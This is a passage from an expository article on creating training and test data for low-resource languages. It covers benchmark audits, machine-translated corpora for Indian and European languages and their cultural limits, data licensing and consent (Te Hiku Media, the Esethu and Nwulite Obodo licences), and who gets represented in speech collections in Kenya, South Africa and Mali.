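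New text can also be used to test models. Sunbird AI's translation test has just 100 sentences per language, but before it existed there was no common way to compare models in most of those languages. Native speakers are also needed to check existing tests. When NVIDIA and AI4Bharat audited MILU, a test based on Indian exams, they removed more than 3,500 faulty questions and repaired others, and the scores of three models rose by about 1.5 points. In a second test, the software that checked whether models had followed instructions was designed for English letters, so it failed on some text in Indian scripts.

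New text could also improve language identification software, which for many small languages has been trained mainly on scripture. Transcripts of Kenyans talking about farming or banking could add examples of everyday Maasai or Kalenjin. Developers could then search old web crawls again and perhaps find blogs and comments that current software misses, which could yield much more text than the few million words transcribed.

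### Teaching a language with translated English

Machine translation is the only one of these methods that can currently produce trillions of tokens in languages with little text. AI4Bharat's earlier corpus, Sangraha, relied on it heavily. *IndicLLMSuite* (2024) reports that Sangraha has 251 billion tokens, of which 162 billion are synthetic. Another 64 billion are in a more carefully checked portion, for which volunteers searched for websites on subjects such as Indian food, health and travel.

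The new corpus from NVIDIA and AI4Bharat has 2.8 trillion tokens in the 22 languages listed in India's constitution, all translated from English. For the 12 largest of these languages, Google's Gemma 4 translated each document and scored the result out of 100. The team kept translations that scored at least 75 and had the model rewrite the others.

The size is somewhat misleading. The tokeniser splits some Indian scripts into very small pieces, so 6.6 billion tokens of English became 50.1 billion tokens of Manipuri without any added content. About 40% of the documents chosen for translation were questions and answers that a language model had written from English web pages. The Manipuri versions of those documents are therefore machine translations of a model's text rather than of the original writer's words.

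The translated text still helped models. In a training mixture with 45 billion tokens in Indian languages, replacing part of the existing public text with the new translations raised scores by 8.0 points on school maths problems and 1.3 points on MILU. In a separate Punjabi-only comparison, adding 30 billion translated tokens to web text raised the MILU score from 59.1 to 65.8, with most of the improvement coming from the first 10 billion. The team ran each setting only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

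The corpus also includes text in Latin letters. On maths problems in Malayalam written this way, a model trained on such text scored 73%, while one trained on translations in Malayalam script scored 30%. The two training mixtures differed in other ways too, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a model can handle a language in its own script and still do poorly when people type it in Latin letters.

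*MultiSynt/MT* (Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues, 2026) found a similar benefit in Europe. The team translated about 100 billion tokens of high-quality English web text into 36 languages. On average across Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish, models trained on translations needed 28 billion tokens to match models trained on 100 billion tokens of native web text. When both were trained on 100 billion tokens, the models trained on translations scored about 15% higher. But the English pages had passed stricter quality filters than the native ones, and Idahl and colleagues acknowledge that this alone could explain the gain. Many of the tests were themselves translated from English, which may favour models trained on translated English.

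Tests written by Norwegians gave the opposite result. Models trained on native Norwegian did better at completing Norwegian idioms and at answering quiz questions from the national broadcaster, and they kept their lead throughout training. In a small blind comparison covering six languages, people also preferred the writing of models trained on native text in five of them.

Velasco and Roque (2025), in *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation*, tested whether translated text could help compensate for scarce native text. They trained one small Tamil model on 5 billion tokens of native text and another on 4.8 billion translated tokens followed by 2.5 billion native ones. The second predicted unseen Tamil better, even though it was trained on half as much native text and the translation software was poor, with a BLEU score of 4.6. In Indonesian, however, models trained on translations needed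 more native text to recognise toxic comments, a task that depends on knowing what people in a particular culture find offensive.

Training on translated text thus seems to teach a model a language's grammar and vocabulary and to carry over general skills such as maths, but the knowledge of the world it carries over comes from the English source. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) points out that translated text may lack the cultural knowledge, names and conventions of the people who speak the target language. For example, a model trained on Maasai translations of American web pages might explain mortgages in fluent Maasai but contain little information about cattle markets.

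Some teams try to correct this by choosing the subject matter. *BhashaKritika* (2025) generated about 540 billion tokens in Indian languages on topics that include Indian philosophy, fashion and daily life. *UPDESH* (2025) suggests giving the model text by native speakers to work from. This should make the result more relevant to local readers, but the wording and omissions would still come from the model. A developer with only a little native text probably does better to combine it with translations than to use either alone, as Idahl and colleagues also recommend.

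### Ownership and consent

People who contribute their words to a corpus may disagree about who should be able to use it. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, built speech-recognition software from recordings that Māori speakers had donated, and has declined to give the recordings to outside technology companies. It sees itself as the guardian of the data, not the owner, and its licence is meant to ensure that Māori benefit from any use. Critics of "data colonialism" argue more broadly that companies in rich countries take data from formerly colonised peoples, as colonisers once took land, and then sell products made from that data back to them.

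The main argument for open release is that restrictions can hurt the people they are meant to protect. Marivate and colleagues note that researchers in low- and middle-income countries often struggle to access restricted datasets. A student in Limpopo can't pay for a licence or commission recordings the way a leading laboratory can. Keeping a language's data out of widely used models may also make those models worse for its speakers. But leading laboratories have far more computing power, so they can profit most from data that is free to everyone.

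Marivate and colleagues released their South African recordings under a standard open licence, which allows any use, including commercial, if users credit the source. They added a statement that restricts uses such as voice cloning, but the licence forbids extra legal restrictions, so the statement may be hard to enforce. The team acknowledges that such licences can undermine a community's control over its material.

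Two African licences try to combine access with some control. The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License sets different terms for users in Africa and other developing countries than for users elsewhere, who may have to share the benefits. The licence from *The Esethu Framework* (2025) puts licensing income into collecting more data and employing local people. Both are at an early stage. The Esethu licence covers nine hours of speech from eight people, too little to show whether the income could pay for larger collections. Enforcement is also uncertain, because the leading laboratories' training summaries are too vague to show whether a laboratory used a particular dataset.

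People can also change their minds about consent after they see what a model does with their work. When the Norwegian team told publishers how much their works had helped, some demanded a new interpretation of the agreements that had allowed their newspapers to be used for language technology. The team withheld its original models and trained replacements on data that excluded about a billion words from those newspapers. The replacements did about as well, but the team had to train them from scratch, which would be far more expensive for a leading laboratory's model.

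### Who speaks for a community

Someone must make decisions for the community under a community licence, just as someone must choose the speakers for a speech collection. The Kenyan project recruited through local mobilisers, often respected figures or leaders, who knew the area and could reassure people who distrusted the project or worried about giving out their phone numbers. This may have been the only practical way to reach many speakers, but people on poor terms with those leaders were probably less likely to be invited.

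The project set quotas for sex and age but still recruited too few people over 50 and, in some areas, too few women. Its app didn't work reliably on older, cheaper phones, and poor rural connections made uploading difficult. Some of the people it missed were those whom unequal internet access had already kept off the web.

In South Africa, the age gap was much larger. People aged 18 to 29 supplied 66% of the recordings, and people over 50 only 1.5%. Women supplied 62%. The organisers recruited partly through online campaigns and universities, and most participants recorded at home after passing checks on their equipment and background noise. This may help explain why so many were young. Older people in rural areas are more likely to use words and expressions that younger speakers have lost, so their absence affects the language in the data as well as the opinions.

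Some projects deliberately limit the range of accents they record. *Dealing with the Hard Facts of Low-Resource African NLP* (2025) describes 612 hours of Bambara speech recorded in Mali from 512 people in the capital and four other places. The organisers focused on the south of the country because similar accents make it easier to train a first speech recogniser. Cultural and security constraints prevented them from recruiting equal numbers of men and women. A model trained on these recordings may work well in the capital but poorly for Bambara speakers elsewhere.

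Organisers also influence what people talk about. The Kenyan project set aside 40% of its data for farming and food, and provided thousands of questions and pictures on those subjects. This helps build an advice service for farmers, but a Maasai herder who wanted to talk about a land dispute would have had to find a question that allowed it and keep the answer within 90 seconds.
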